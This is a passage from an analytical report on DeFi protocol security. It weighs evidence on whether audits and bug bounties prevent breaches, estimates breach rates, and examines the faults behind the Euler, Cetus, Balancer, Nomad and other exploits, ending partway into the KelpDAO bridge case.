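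The matched comparison shows no benefit from audits, even though auditors find serious faults and developers repair many of them. One possible explanation is that matching can only balance what researchers measure. Two lending protocols with equal deposits can differ greatly in how complicated their code is, and the one with more complicated code has more reason to pay for an audit. Another explanation is that an audit cannot prevent the theft of a key, which dilutes any effect on the total number of breaches.

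An audit may also make a protocol a more attractive target. Knechel and colleagues found that protocols' token prices were about 19% higher than expected in the three months after an audit. If an audit attracts money and that money attracts attackers, attempted attacks could increase even as the code becomes safer.

The study's other test of audits in general uses an instrument, an outside event that affects breaches only by changing how many protocols get audited. In August 2022 the FBI advised investors to check whether a DeFi protocol had been audited. In response, audit rates rose about 11 percentage points more among protocols run by token-holder votes than among others. However, the resulting estimate of how audits affect breaches has a margin of error eight times its size. It is consistent with either a large benefit or a large harm, so it adds almost nothing to the matched comparison.

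A protocol's function predicts breaches much better than whether it was audited. In the unmatched regression, lending protocols had about four times the odds of a breach. Beyer also finds that lenders suffer more breaches than any other type of protocol, although those breaches account for less than 10% of the money lost. A lender's contracts value collateral and determine when to sell it, which gives an attacker more to manipulate than a contract that only holds deposits.

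### Whether better auditors help

Landsman and colleagues also report that audits by "top-tier" firms reduce breaches. They define a top-tier firm as one that was among the three largest by market share over the previous six months, so the label measures popularity and is only an indirect measure of quality.

Before any correction for which protocols hire auditors, those with top auditors had 45% higher odds of a breach than those with no auditor. The study then applies a Heckman correction, which models which protocols choose to hire an auditor and adjusts for that choice when comparing the audited ones. Among the 1,849 audited protocols in this test, there was no statistically significant difference in breaches between those with top auditors and the rest.

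The favourable results come from two instruments. One is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which made it easier for developers to check code themselves. Landsman and colleagues argue that this reduced the need for expensive auditors most at protocols with public code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Those protocols did become 17 percentage points less likely to hire a top auditor. The researchers infer from this drop that top auditors lower the chance of a breach, with a coefficient of −1.710.

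That number is a coefficient from a probit model, so it measures movement along the horizontal axis of a bell curve. It can't be a change in probability, since no probability can fall by 171 percentage points. From the average breach rate of 4.9%, a shift of −1.710 would lower the chance of a breach to about 0.04%. Audits would then have to prevent more than 99% of breaches, including those caused by stolen keys, which isn't credible. At best, the estimate suggests that audits reduce breaches, without showing by how much. The paper also calls the effect on losses significant, but its table gives an estimate of −5.488 with a standard error of 5.145, which is compatible with no effect.

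Even the direction of the estimated effect depends on ChatGPT having affected breaches only through the choice of auditor. The estimate implies that, after ChatGPT's release, new protocols with public repositories suffered more breaches relative to others. Fewer top audits could explain this, but so could faults in code written with AI, or attackers using AI to search public code. Landsman and colleagues themselves show that developers had come to rely on ChatGPT, by finding that they published less code on days when it was down. The study also checks whether the two groups of protocols behaved alike before the release, but five of the twelve months in that check fall after it.

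The second instrument uses the blockchains each protocol runs on. The argument is that where token holders govern many protocols, the community does more of the checking and developers have less need of a top auditor. This test also favours top auditors, with a coefficient of −1.541, but it covers only 192 protocols, about nine of which would have been breached at the average rate.

In simpler regressions in the study's appendix, protocols with top auditors were 0.3 percentage points more likely to suffer a breach within 180 days of launch and 0.3 points less likely within a year. Neither difference is statistically significant, and both are far smaller than the probit estimates imply.

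The researchers may have become more cautious. An abstract of the same study on Lyandres's website, *Auditing decentralized finance (DeFi) protocols* (Lyandres, 2024), appears to be later than the October 2025 draft. It describes the evidence as "descriptive" and still reports no significant link between audits and breaches. It no longer says that top auditors or bug bounties make breaches less likely, although it says both help sustain trust.

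Users seem to believe that the choice of auditor matters. Knechel and colleagues studied 28 breaches and found that protocols which shared an auditor with the victim lost roughly 5% to 9% of their deposits in the week or so afterward. The drop doesn't show whether depositors judged those auditors correctly.

### The effect of bug bounties

Bug bounties plausibly have an advantage over audits because they pay for results and continue as long as the code is in use. They have also uncovered dangerous flaws, including a critical one in the Wormhole bridge that earned an outside researcher $10 million in 2022. Code4rena, which runs short contests in which dozens of reviewers compete for a prize, reports more than 950 high-severity flaws from about 280 contests, or between three and four per contest, though nobody knows how many of these an attacker would have found.

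Landsman and colleagues tried to measure the effect on breaches with monthly data on their protocols, 99,818 protocol-months in all. They report three estimates:

| Comparison | Estimated change in the chance of a breach |
|---|---|
| Protocols with and without a bounty programme | −0.4 percentage points |
| The same protocol with and without one | −1.7 points |
| ChatGPT's release as an instrument | −27.9 points |

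The instrument's estimate that a bounty lowers the chance of a breach by 28 percentage points is impossible for an ordinary protocol, because only about 4% of protocols suffered a breach even in their first six months. The estimate of 1.7 points is also hard to believe, because it exceeds the average chance of a breach. That average is around 1.2% if each month's outcome counts any breach in the following six months, given about 200 breaches over 99,818 protocol-months. A reduction of 0.4 points would be a third of the average, which is at least possible.

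Using ChatGPT's release here also weakens the earlier result for top auditors. One estimate assumes that the release affected breaches only through the hiring of top auditors, and the other assumes that it did so only through the use of bounties. If the release changed both, neither estimate isolates the effect it is meant to measure.

The timing of bounty programmes also makes their effect hard to measure. Landsman and colleagues find that a breach raises the chance that a protocol starts a programme within six months by 15 to 20 percentage points, from about 10%. Many programmes therefore start just after a breach, so a before-and-after comparison of the same protocol would make them look protective even if they did nothing. Programmes also tend to start after a protocol launches, when its most dangerous months may have passed, and the study's listed controls don't include a protocol's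 age. Bounties probably prevent some breaches, but these estimates can't establish how many.

### Working out the rate for an audited protocol

By Bayes' rule, the chance that an audited protocol is breached equals the share of all protocols that are breached, multiplied by the share of breached protocols that had audits and divided by the share of all protocols that have audits.

chance for an audited protocol = share breached × share of victims audited ÷ share of protocols audited

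Of the 4,108 protocols, about 1,890 (46%) had audits and 2,218 did not. About 200 suffered a breach. If 48% of those had audits, as in Beyer's data, then 96 of the 1,890 audited protocols suffered a breach, or 5.1%. If 60% had audits, as in CoinGecko's data, the number is 120, or 6.3%.

One passage in the study uses an audit rate of 42%, without identifying the protocols it covers. Using that rate would raise the range to 5.6–7.0%, but 46% is the better choice because it describes the full sample.

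The answer is sensitive to the share of victims with audits. Hacken found that only 6 of 28 contract breaches in the first quarter of 2026, or 21%, hit audited protocols. Using that share instead reverses the comparison:

| Share of victims with audits | Audited protocols breached | Unaudited protocols breached |
|---|---|---|
| 21% (Hacken, one quarter) | 2.3% | 7.1% |
| 48% (Beyer) | 5.1% | 4.7% |
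| 60% (CoinGecko) | 6.3% | 3.6% |

The table's rows cover different populations. The 4,108 protocols had launched by January 2025, while CoinGecko counts breaches from January 2025 onwards, and both Beyer and CoinGecko include centralised exchanges. Record keepers also define "audited" differently, as the previous section explained. The table therefore can't show whether audits help.

A calculation within one population gives a similar result for audited protocols. If their odds of a breach were 36% higher than those of unaudited protocols, as in the unmatched regression by Landsman and colleagues, and the overall rate was 4.9%, about 5.6% of audited protocols and 4.2% of unaudited ones were breached. Zhou and colleagues found a rate of 4.1% for audited protocols, using a different set of protocols and an earlier period. A figure of around 5% is therefore reasonable. It includes breaches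 of every kind, over a period that differs from protocol to protocol, and is not an annual rate.

Only some of these breaches came through code that auditors had reviewed. In CoinGecko's data, this was true for 16 to 27 of 147 audited victims, or 11% to 18%. A first estimate based on that share puts the chance of a breach through a flaw in reviewed code between 0.6% and 1.2%.

This estimate may be too low for DeFi. The study's breaches come from DeFi, but CoinGecko's incidents include thefts from exchanges, where code is seldom at fault. In Immunefi's data, which exclude exchanges, faults in the logic of individual protocols caused 89% of losses in 2025, though some of that code had not been audited.

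Feng and colleagues examined 43 attacks on audited projects up to April 2022 and checked each audit report for the flaw that the attackers had used. Auditors had looked for the flaw and missed it in 11 cases, and had reported it in 7. These 18 cases are 42% of the attacks, which would put the chance of a breach through reviewed code at 2.1% to 2.7%. Counting only the 11 misses gives 1.3% to 1.6%. The reports didn't mention the flaw in the other 25 cases, some of which may also have involved reviewed code.

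The breach rate is therefore better reported as a range, roughly 0.6% to 2.7%, than as a single figure. The upper end is more than four times the lower end, mainly because researchers disagree about which breaches to count as failures in reviewed code.

### Soon after launch and later

Most breaches happen in the months after launch. If 80% of them happen in the first six months, an overall breach rate of 5.1% to 6.3% for audited protocols means that about 4.1% to 5.1% are breached in that period and 1.0% to 1.3% afterwards. Landsman and colleagues report this early concentration for both audited and unaudited protocols, though it is stronger for unaudited ones.

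The monthly data, which follow the average protocol for about 24 months, give rough annual rates. About 160 breaches occurred in the first six months, a rate of 0.65% of protocols a month. The other 40 or so occurred over the remaining months, a rate of 0.05% a month, or about 0.6% a year. On these figures, the monthly chance of a breach after the first six months is about a twelfth of what it was before. The average over the whole period is 2.4% a year.

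The true fall in the breach rate is probably smaller. Protocols launched near the end of the study had little time to suffer a late breach, which inflates the share of breaches that come early. The monthly data also appear to include protocols after their developers abandoned them. If half of the later months belonged to empty protocols that nobody would attack, the later breach rate for active ones would be about 1.3% a year.

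Surviving for six months also doesn't make a given contract safer. The surviving protocols are stronger on average than the ones that launched because attackers find the easiest targets first. An unnoticed flaw remains in the code, and the reward for finding it grows as the contract gathers deposits. Hacken's *2025 Yearly Security Report* describes a pattern of attacks on old code that developers had considered "battle-tested". An upgrade can also introduce new faults into a protocol that has run safely for years.

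### Losses as a share of assets

Another way to check these rates is to divide the money stolen in a year by the money at risk. Immunefi did this for 2025, using each blockchain's average deposits over the year. Losses came to about 0.42% of deposits on both Ethereum and Solana, and 0.33% on BNB Chain.

Immunefi describes the ratios as approximate. When one exploit hits several blockchains, Immunefi counts the full loss against each of them. The $128 million theft from Balancer therefore counts in full on six blockchains, which greatly inflates the ratios of the smaller ones. Without Balancer, the ratio is roughly 0.6% on Base and 0.49% on OP Mainnet, close to the figures for the large blockchains.

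The loss rate of 0.4% is about a sixth of the average breach rate of 2.4% a year, but the breach rate counts every protocol equally, whether it holds $50,000 or $5 billion. The loss rate mostly reflects the largest protocols, which are probably older and better defended. Many breaches also take only part of a protocol's money. The loss rate is much closer to the breach rate of 0.6% a year for protocols past their first six months, so the two sources are at least compatible.

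Losses can fall without breaches becoming rarer. Immunefi reports that DeFi losses fell from $2.62 billion in 2022 to $534 million in 2024, then rose to $680 million in 2025. Over the same three years, the median loss fell from $6 million to $1.5 million. Immunefi also notes that the number of incidents has been climbing. The typical breach has therefore become smaller, but the data don't show that rules in code fail less often.

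### What insurance adds

Insurance premiums could provide an independent estimate of the risk, because insurers lose money if they underestimate it. If $100,000 of cover costs $2,000 a year, an insurer that expects to make a profit must expect its average yearly payout to be below 2% of the cover. DeFi policies would be especially informative about guardrails, since many pay only for verified failures of contracts or infrastructure and exclude human error, stolen keys and market swings.

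The on-chain insurance market is too small to price the risk of a breach reliably. According to Crowdfund Insider's account of CoinGecko's report, active cover at the leading on-chain insurers fell from $163.2 million to $130.2 million. By August 2026, five of the nine insurers had become inactive or moved into other businesses. High premiums put off buyers, and the perceived risk put off the investors whose money backs the policies. A high premium may therefore reflect a shortage of capital as much as the chance of a breach.

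Payouts don't give a failure rate either. They total about $33 million, or a quarter of the active cover, but they built up over several years, while the cover figure is for a single date. Many breaches also never lead to a payout because the cover excludes them. Both amounts are small compared with the losses. The KelpDAO theft alone, at $292 million, was more than twice all the active cover.

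## Faults inside code that auditors had reviewed

Attackers breach an estimated 0.6% to 2.7% of audited protocols through reviewed code, depending on which breaches count. Post-mortems of individual breaches show why this is hard to decide. Three of the largest breaches hit protocols that had paid for several audits. Euler, a lender, lost $197 million in March 2023. Cetus, an exchange, lost $223 million in May 2025, and Balancer, another exchange, lost more than $120 million in November 2025. Many of the published accounts come from the protocols and their auditors, who have reputations to protect. The accounts largely agree on what was wrong with the code and differ mainly on who should have caught it.

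### Euler: a function without the usual check

Euler let people deposit tokens and borrow against them. A borrower's collateral had to cover the debt after any operation that moved the borrower's assets. If a debt exceeds its collateral, the borrower has no reason to repay, and the protocol can't recover the full debt by selling the collateral.

The developers enforced this rule function by function. According to Stephens, the chief executive of the audit firm Veridise, the functions for deposits, withdrawals and transfers ended with a solvency check. The donateToReserves function had no such check. It let users give some of their deposit to the protocol's reserves, which reduced their collateral but not their debt.

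Euler Labs, the company behind the protocol, has explained that it added the donation function while fixing a smaller flaw, which an outside researcher had reported through the bug bounty. That flaw let a thief take the first deposit in a new market. The developers' first fix worked for new markets but not for some existing ones, so they wrote the donation function to correct those. They sent the change to their most recent auditor, which also insured the protocol for $10 million and so had its own money at stake. The change went live in July 2022. Neither the auditor nor anyone hoping for Euler's $1 million bounty reported the missing check.

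The function looks harmless on its own, because people don't normally gain by giving away their collateral. Stephens identifies two other features that made donating profitable. Users could borrow up to 95% of the value of their deposit, so a loan could start close to insolvency. Whoever took over an unsafe loan received the collateral at a discount, which grew to as much as 20% as the loan's condition worsened. Someone who both borrowed and took over the loan could therefore gain more from the discount than the donation had cost, and leave the protocol with the unpaid debt. The attacker took about $197 million this way, and later returned what could be recovered.

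At least one audit covered Euler's faulty function. Rekt's *Euler Finance* names the auditor as Sherlock, which accepted responsibility for missing the flaw. CryptoPotato reported that Omniscia, another of Euler's six auditors, said none of its audits had covered the function. These statements can both be true, because the six auditors may not have all reviewed the same code.

### Cetus: a check with the wrong limit

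Cetus ran pools of tokens on the Sui blockchain. Anyone could deposit tokens in return for a share of a pool, and the code calculated how many tokens the share required. One step in this calculation could overflow, meaning that the result was too large for the space reserved for it. The leading digits were then lost, leaving a much smaller number.

On a four-digit counter, multiplying a number by 10 is safe only if the number is below 1,000. The number 1,001 would become 10,010, but the counter would keep only the last four digits, 0010. If that result were a price, the buyer would pay 10 instead of 10,010. A check before the multiplication should therefore reject any number of 1,000 or more. Cetus's code had such a check, but its limit was too high, equivalent to 9,000 in this example.

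The real numbers were much larger. Dedaub's *The Cetus AMM $200M Hack* (2025) explains that the check should have rejected anything from 2^192 upwards, but the limit in the code was almost 2^64 (about 18 billion billion) times higher. Move, the programming language that Sui uses, did not catch the error either. It stops a program when an addition or multiplication produces too large a result, but not when a shift of digits to the left does, and Cetus used a shift. The attacker could therefore obtain an enormous share of a pool for a single unit of a token. BlockSec's *#1 Cetus Incident* (2026) calls the resulting theft of about $223 million the largest DeFi hack of 2025.

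In early 2023 the firm OtterSec reviewed an earlier version of the program, written for the Aptos blockchain, and found that this step had no overflow check. OtterSec recommended one, and adding it solved the problem. When the developers moved the program to Sui a couple of months later, they gave the check the wrong limit. Dedaub reports that OtterSec and another firm, MoveBit, audited the Sui version without finding the error. A third firm, Zellic, audited it in April 2025, a month before the theft, and reported only informational findings.

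The check was in a separate library of mathematical functions, which Dedaub thinks may have been outside the scope of the audits. That would explain why three firms missed an error in such an important calculation, but none of the accounts establishes whether the library was in scope. The library was more closely tied to Cetus than some descriptions suggest. Cetus's incident report attributes the fault to an open-source library, and crypto.news calls the library third-party code, but the address of the repair shows that the library was stored under Cetus's own name. ChainCatcher also reports that Cetus released the repair itself. The repair only corrected a limit and made the comparison also reject a number exactly equal to that limit.

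Cetus has also said that the fault was unrelated to another arithmetic bug that earlier auditors had flagged. The Aptos finding is harder to dismiss, because it concerned the same step of the same calculation. It would have given later reviewers a good reason to test whether the new check worked.

### Balancer: rounding in the wrong direction

A Balancer pool holds several tokens and uses a formula to price trades between them. A trader can choose how much of one token to take out, and the pool calculates how much of another the trader must pay. The code works in whole units, so it often has to round, and the usual rule is to round in the pool's favour. Certora, one of the firms that had reviewed the code, explains in *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) that one step instead rounded down the amount the trader was taking, so the pool charged for slightly less than it handed over.

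Such an error usually doesn't matter, but it does when the amounts traded are very small. Suppose, as an invented example, that one unit of token B is worth 1.1 units of token A. A trader who takes 1,000,009 units of B should pay 1,100,009.9 units of A. If the pool rounds this down to 1,100,009, it loses 0.9 of a unit, less than a millionth of the price. A trader who takes 9 units of B should pay 9.9 units of A. If the pool rounds this down to 9, it again loses 0.9 of a unit, but that is now about 9% of the price. If it rounded up to 10 instead, it would gain 0.1 of a unit.

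A unit is a minute fraction of a token, so even a 9% discount on nine units is worth practically nothing. But small errors can accumulate, and their effect depends on how much the pool holds. If repeated errors make a pool lose ten units out of a billion, the value of each share in the pool hardly changes, but losing ten out of a hundred lowers it by 10%. Any trade that relies on the share value, however large, is then mispriced by 10%. The balances of Balancer's affected pools could become very low for a short time, which is how an error of less than one unit grew into a loss of more than $100 million.

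The developers knew about the rounding. A comment in the code described its expected impact as "minimal", and an earlier version added that there would be no error unless someone replaced a certain scaling function. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the audit firm OpenZeppelin, describe how this condition stopped holding. The original function only adjusted for the number of decimal places in each token by multiplying by a power of ten, which left nothing to round. From July 2021, the developers added new kinds of pool in which the function also multiplied by an exchange rate, such as 1.058, so the result usually had a fraction. The pool type that attackers mainly targeted in 2025 dates from 20 September 2021.

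CryptoSlate's *DeFi’s old hack vectors are fading* (2026) repeats a widely quoted claim that eleven audits failed to catch the fault. Balancer's own list contains eleven audits by four firms, but only three of the audits covered this pool type, which had a different name at first. Two others covered an access-control contract that was not yet deployed, and one covered a pool type marked as unused. According to the list, developers also changed some contracts after the audits.

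One of the three relevant audits reported the weakness. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) recounts that the firm noticed the rounding in October 2021 but couldn't determine whether anyone could exploit it in the pools as they were then set up. The firm therefore rated the finding "undetermined severity" and recommended automated tests with large numbers of random inputs. Trail of Bits describes the review as covering linear pools, a related type. In Balancer's list, the review also covers the type that attackers later emptied, so the faulty combination may have been in scope only weeks after the developers created it.

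The other two relevant audits took place in September 2022. Trail of Bits reviewed the pools again, but its instructions excluded the library containing the mathematical formulas. Certora combined a manual review with machine-checked proofs, none of which covered rounding in individual trades.

Estimates of the loss range from about $121 million to $128 million. The lower figure comes from Balancer's post-mortem, according to AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack*. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) puts the total at more than $125 million, including losses at projects that had copied Balancer's code. About $45 million of that total was reportedly recovered.

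### Combinations and extreme values

Euler and Balancer each contained parts that looked acceptable separately but were dangerous together. Euler's donation function was harmful only in combination with the generous borrowing limit and the growing discount. Balancer's rounding was harmless until the scaling function used values other than powers of ten. In Cetus, by contrast, the check was wrong on its own, but the error would have shown up only with numbers far larger than ordinary users would enter.

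An attack in November 2025 on yETH, a token pool of the DeFi protocol Yearn, involved both problems. Vora, Lei and colleagues (2026), also of OpenZeppelin, explain that the pool calculated its supply of shares by repeated approximation, a method that works only while the balances stay within a certain range. The attacker pushed the balances outside that range. Repeated rounding down then reduced a term in the calculation to zero, and the pool issued far too many shares. The attacker also ran start-up code meant for a new, empty pool. In that code, a subtraction that should have given a negative number gave an enormous positive one, and the pool issued about 2.35 × 10^56 shares.

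Yearn's developers assumed that the balances would stay within a normal range and that the start-up code would run only once. Both assumptions would have held in ordinary use, so tests based on typical trades would have given the right results.

Combinations are also difficult to review because there are so many of them. Suppose a protocol has 20 functions and its developers add one more. An auditor has only one new function to read, but it forms 20 new pairs with the existing functions and 190 new groups of three. Most of these are irrelevant, but somebody has to identify the ones that matter. At Euler, an attacker could profit from the flaw only by combining the new function with two existing features.

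Stephens argues that finding Euler's missing check was easier than deciding whether anyone could profit from it, because that depended on code the upgrade hadn't changed. Auditors who review an upgrade are often asked to check only the new lines, so they can do exactly what the client asked and still miss such a flaw.

A simple automated test could have located the faulty function in Euler's contract. Veridise wrote a rule requiring every function that can change a user's balance to run the solvency check before it finishes. When the firm applied the rule to the contract, only the donation function violated it. Veridise already knew about the flaw when it wrote the rule, and it sells this kind of analysis, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems. But the rule follows from the basic purpose of a lender, so the developers could have written it without knowing how an attack would work.

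### Warnings that looked too small to matter

Balancer had received several warnings about rounding. In an audit of its first version, OpenZeppelin found that rounding didn't always favour the pool. It rated the problem low severity because users could take only "dust amounts", but added that exploiting the errors might be profitable in extreme conditions. In October 2021, Trail of Bits also reported a rounding problem, whose severity it listed as undetermined.

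The next warning, in August 2023, was much stronger. Immunefi's *Balancer Rounding Error Bugfix Review* describes how an outside researcher reported a critical rounding fault in Balancer's linear pools that put $242 million at risk. Balancer paid the researcher $1 million, and users withdrew most of the money at risk within two days. Attackers still stole more than $2.12 million, according to BlockSec. Balancer's developers and auditors now knew that a rounding error in this family of pools could expose a lot of money to theft, but the related fault in the other pool type remained for another two years.

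Trail of Bits argues that few people in the industry saw rounding as a serious risk in 2021, when the largest thefts came from stolen keys and faulty access controls. This is a reasonable explanation for the original rating. The firm was more concerned than most. It had found several rounding problems in Balancer's code that April and written an appendix on how to handle them, but it couldn't tell whether this one was exploitable.

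The explanation is weaker for the years after 2023. That year, thieves used a rounding fault to drain Hundred Finance, a lender, and attackers later exploited the same fault in several other protocols. In April 2025, seven months before the attack on Balancer, Certora wrote that tiny rounding mistakes had cost DeFi protocols more than $100 million. But an audit normally ends with its report, so an old rating stands unless somebody reconsiders it. Trail of Bits rated the arithmetic in Balancer's linear pools "Moderate" in 2021. It has since become stricter, and would now rate any code without a comprehensive approach to rounding "Weak".

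Auditors' severity ratings can also understate such faults. *Bera Bex Security Review* (0xIcingdeath, Xiaoming90 and colleagues, 2024) rates flaws by impact and likelihood. A flaw that could cost a protocol more than 10% of its assets has a high impact, but if exploiting it "requires stars to align", its likelihood is low and its severity only medium. Developers "must" fix a high-severity flaw but only "should" fix a medium one. This scale suits accidents, in which rare conditions arise by chance, but an attacker can create those conditions deliberately, as the thieves did at Balancer by reducing the pools' balances.

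Perez and Livshits found that attackers exploit only a small share of the contracts that automated tools flag, so treating every minor finding as an emergency would be impractical. Most rounding errors are probably harmless. But "undetermined" severity does not mean "low" severity, and Balancer's developers needed someone to work out whether the severity was in fact low.

### One fault in many places

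Balancer had deployed the same code on several blockchains, and other projects had copied it. Trail of Bits counts nine networks where attackers exploited the fault. They stole about $3 million from Beets, a copy on the Sonic blockchain, according to Vora and colleagues. CertiK's *Balancer Incident Analysis* reports that another $12 million or so came from Berachain, but the operator of an automated trading program intercepted it and promised to return it.

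Berachain had paid for a separate audit of its copy of Balancer's code. Between 27 September and 23 October 2024, about a year before the attack, 0xIcingdeath and colleagues spent three weeks reviewing it and found ten issues, none above low severity. They saw that a copy can inherit old problems, so they listed earlier faults in Balancer's code, at least two of which involved incorrect rounding, and advised Berachain to document each one and how it had dealt with it. They rated the risk as low severity, and Berachain acknowledged it. The auditors warned in their report that the review was a "snapshot in time" and no guarantee against a hack.

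A project that copies code may also rely on the original audits. BurrBear, which built on Balancer's code, lists ten of Balancer's audits along with its own. One of BurrBear's audits focused on the contracts it had added, so users had to rely on the older reports for much of the rest. Those reports protect the copy no better than they protected Balancer, and they don't cover how the new parts interact with the old ones.

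Shared libraries can spread faults in the same way. *Hack Track* (2025), by the blockchain payment-tracing company Merkle Science, states that the library flaw behind the Cetus theft was not unique to Cetus, although Cetus was the first and worst affected.

Copying code is still often sensible, because new code would have faults of its own and would be untested in use. But when protocols share code, their failures are no longer independent. If ten protocols each have a 1% chance of a breach in a year, the chance that all ten are breached is negligible when their code is unrelated, but 1% when they run the same code and a shared fault is the only risk. Record keepers also have to decide whether to count the attacks on Balancer, Berachain and Beets as one breach or three, which changes the measured rate but not the number of faults.

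### How well the auditors' explanations hold up

In their replies, the auditors cited later changes to the code and the limited scope and time of their reviews. Later changes did play a part, since each of the three faults was introduced with a change to an existing design.

| Protocol | Change that introduced the fault | Time until the breach | Whether auditors reviewed the faulty lines |
|---|---|---|---|
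| Euler | A repair added the donation function | 8 months | Yes; Sherlock missed the flaw |
| Cetus | Developers moved the program to Sui | About 2 years | Unclear; the library may have been out of scope |
| Balancer | New pools multiplied amounts by an exchange rate | 4 years | At least in part; Trail of Bits reported the weakness |

In two of the cases, the change was related to a repair. Euler's donation function completed the fix for a smaller flaw, and the Cetus check failed to catch the fault it was written to prevent. Developers and auditors may be less suspicious of code that is supposed to make a program safer.

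The earlier audits couldn't have found the faults, because the programs changed afterward. But auditors also reviewed all three programs after the changes, and the changes don't explain why those audits failed to prevent the thefts.

In OpenZeppelin's account, Brener and colleagues write that the developers added the vulnerable code after the firm's audit and that this code was never in scope. Their own dates only partly support the claim about timing. The first pool with an exchange rate appeared on 16 July 2021, more than five weeks before the firm's second audit began. The linear pools followed on 1 September, during the audit, and the pool type that attackers mainly targeted came ten days after it ended. Scope is the better defence, because the second audit covered changes to an existing pool type and its formulas, not the new pools.

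Trail of Bits likewise notes that its 2022 review excluded the mathematics library. But Brener and colleagues trace the fault to how the pool contracts scaled and rounded amounts, which suggests that the error was outside the library. The exclusion may still have mattered, because the library contained the formula that turned the rounded amounts into a price. Without reviewing that formula, auditors would have had difficulty judging how much damage the rounding could do.

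These limits may excuse individual auditors, but depositors' money still depends on all the code working together. Brener and colleagues note that Balancer's four audit firms had each examined different parts. They recommend that protocols keep at least one security firm on a long-term retainer to follow the code as it changes. OpenZeppelin would benefit from such retainers. Balancer's history gives the idea only limited support. Trail of Bits had done at least five reviews for Balancer by the end of 2022, and Certora had worked with its developers for about four years by the time of the attack. A long relationship probably helps only if the firm is also hired to check how the parts interact.

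Time is the most convincing of the three explanations. Wade and Eskandari (2020) had two weeks, or four person-weeks, to review Balancer's first version, and they focused on its high-level logic. Attackers had four years to study the faulty pools in the second version. Attackers can also search many protocols for a single fault, whereas an auditor has to find every serious fault in one. DL News' *How Euler overcame ‘fragilities’ and came back from a $200m hack* (2025) reports that a 20-year-old who claimed to be Euler's attacker said they had reviewed about 20 projects first.

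More time doesn't guarantee that reviewers will find a flaw. Euler's was a single missing line in one function, and it stayed in public code for eight months. After the theft, Euler's developers spent seven months on the security of their next version and paid millions of dollars for 45 audits by 13 firms. This is a good indication of how far their confidence in six audits had fallen, but it isn't enough to estimate how much each additional audit reduces the risk.

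OpenZeppelin also points out that its auditors have found more than 700 critical and high-severity flaws in code before it went into use. This is good evidence that audits catch dangerous faults, but it doesn't show what proportion they catch, because nobody knows how many serious flaws the same audits missed.

The uncertainty about scope greatly affects the estimated losses. If CoinGecko's total for in-scope flaws includes Cetus and Balancer, leaving both out would cut these flaws' share of all losses from 11% to about 1%. The number of breaches would fall by only two, so the estimate based on CoinGecko's count would drop only slightly, from 0.6–1.2% of audited protocols to 0.5–1.1%.

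## Breaches that came from outside the reviewed code

Attackers breached at least 120 of the 147 audited victims in CoinGecko's data without exploiting a flaw in code that auditors had reviewed. They used code that developers had changed or abandoned, weak settings, false prices or messages, or the authority of people who could approve transfers. Someone could usually have checked the part that failed, but often nobody was responsible for doing so.

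### Nomad: an untested repair

Nomad was a bridge, so its contracts relied on messages about deposits on other blockchains. On 21 June 2022, Nomad's developers updated the contract that checked these messages. The update had a fault that made the contract accept any message it had not already processed, even if nobody had made a deposit. Attackers began exploiting the fault on 1 August, and copycats repeated the first theft in hundreds of nearly identical transactions. Within hours, the attackers and copycats had taken about $186 million.

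*In the Matter of Illusory Systems, Inc* is a complaint by the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission, against the company behind Nomad. It alleges that the fault came from an interaction between the new code and a value already in the contract's initial settings.

As a rough comparison, suppose a door lock's list of valid passes contains a blank entry left over from installation. The entry is harmless as long as the lock rejects anyone without a pass before checking the list. An update then makes the lock treat a missing pass as a blank one and check it against the list. Since the list contains a blank entry, the door now opens for anyone without a pass.

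Nomad's developers had made the update in response to an audit, so the fault came from a repair, as it did at Euler. The FTC alleges that Nomad mostly tested whether its contracts accepted valid messages and did not test whether they rejected certain invalid ones. One test with a false message would probably have exposed the fault, if the test contract had the same initial value as the live one.

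Two security firms draw different lessons. CertiK's *Nomad Bridge Exploit Incident Analysis* attributes the bug to mistakes in the deployment settings, which conventional audits assume to be correct. Tong, in *You Could Have Found the Nomad Hack*, writes that the vulnerable code was unaudited, so anyone who compared the live code with the audited version would have known where to look. The FTC's account supports both, since the old value and the new code were harmful only in combination and a reviewer needed to see them together.

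Tong also argues that people could have spotted the bug months before the theft. The faulty code was live for less than six weeks, so this can only be true if the developers published it well before deploying it.

Auditors had reviewed Nomad's code, but not the version that attackers exploited. Tong counts Nomad among 15 unaudited protocols in a list of the 20 largest hacks, while Beyer counts it among the largest breaches of audited protocols.

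Nomad could have sent the repair back for review to the auditors whose finding prompted it, but testing it was the company's own responsibility. The FTC alleges that an engineer had warned the chief executive months earlier that the rush to release code left no time for proper tests, and that a serious flaw had already reached the live system as a result. The complaint also alleges that Nomad lacked adequate security staff.

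### Raydium and Thetanuts: old contracts that still worked

Raydium, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, lost $1.34 million in the second quarter of 2026 through contracts that it had already replaced. According to Hacken, Raydium had disabled deposits to the old contracts on its website but not on the blockchain, so anyone, including an attacker, could still deposit by calling the contracts directly.

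Thetanuts, which runs investment vaults that pool users' deposits, lost $2.1 million through an error in how an older vault calculated withdrawals. Hacken classifies the vault as outside every current security control, but auditors had reviewed it once, and a deployed contract's code usually doesn't change. Unless the developers had altered the vault or left the calculation out of the audit's scope, the auditors read the faulty formula and missed the error. In that case, the loss was partly a review failure like Euler's, and the later neglect only removed further chances to find the mistake.

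Old contracts can also contain faults that newer programming tools prevent. The largest loss from a contract fault in the first quarter of 2026 was $26.4 million at Truebit. Hacken's *Q1 2026 Security & Compliance Report* (2026) attributes it to an overflow in a contract about five years old. Solidity, the language the contract was written in, now stops overflowing calculations by default, but a new version of the language doesn't change contracts already on a blockchain. Truebit's loss was more than three times the combined losses of Raydium, Thetanuts and Aztec, the three protocols that Hacken lists under abandoned infrastructure in the second quarter.

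The developers are best placed to check old contracts, because they know what they have deployed and can see which contracts still hold money. But an old version can seem fully retired once it disappears from the website, and users who still have deposits in it may not know that the protection no longer covers them.

### KelpDAO: a bridge with one verifier

KelpDAO's bridge used software from the company LayerZero to carry messages between blockchains. Each project that uses this software chooses its verifiers, which are services that watch one blockchain and sign statements about it for use on another. The project also decides how many verifiers must confirm a message before its contract acts. KelpDAO required only one verifier, which LayerZero ran.

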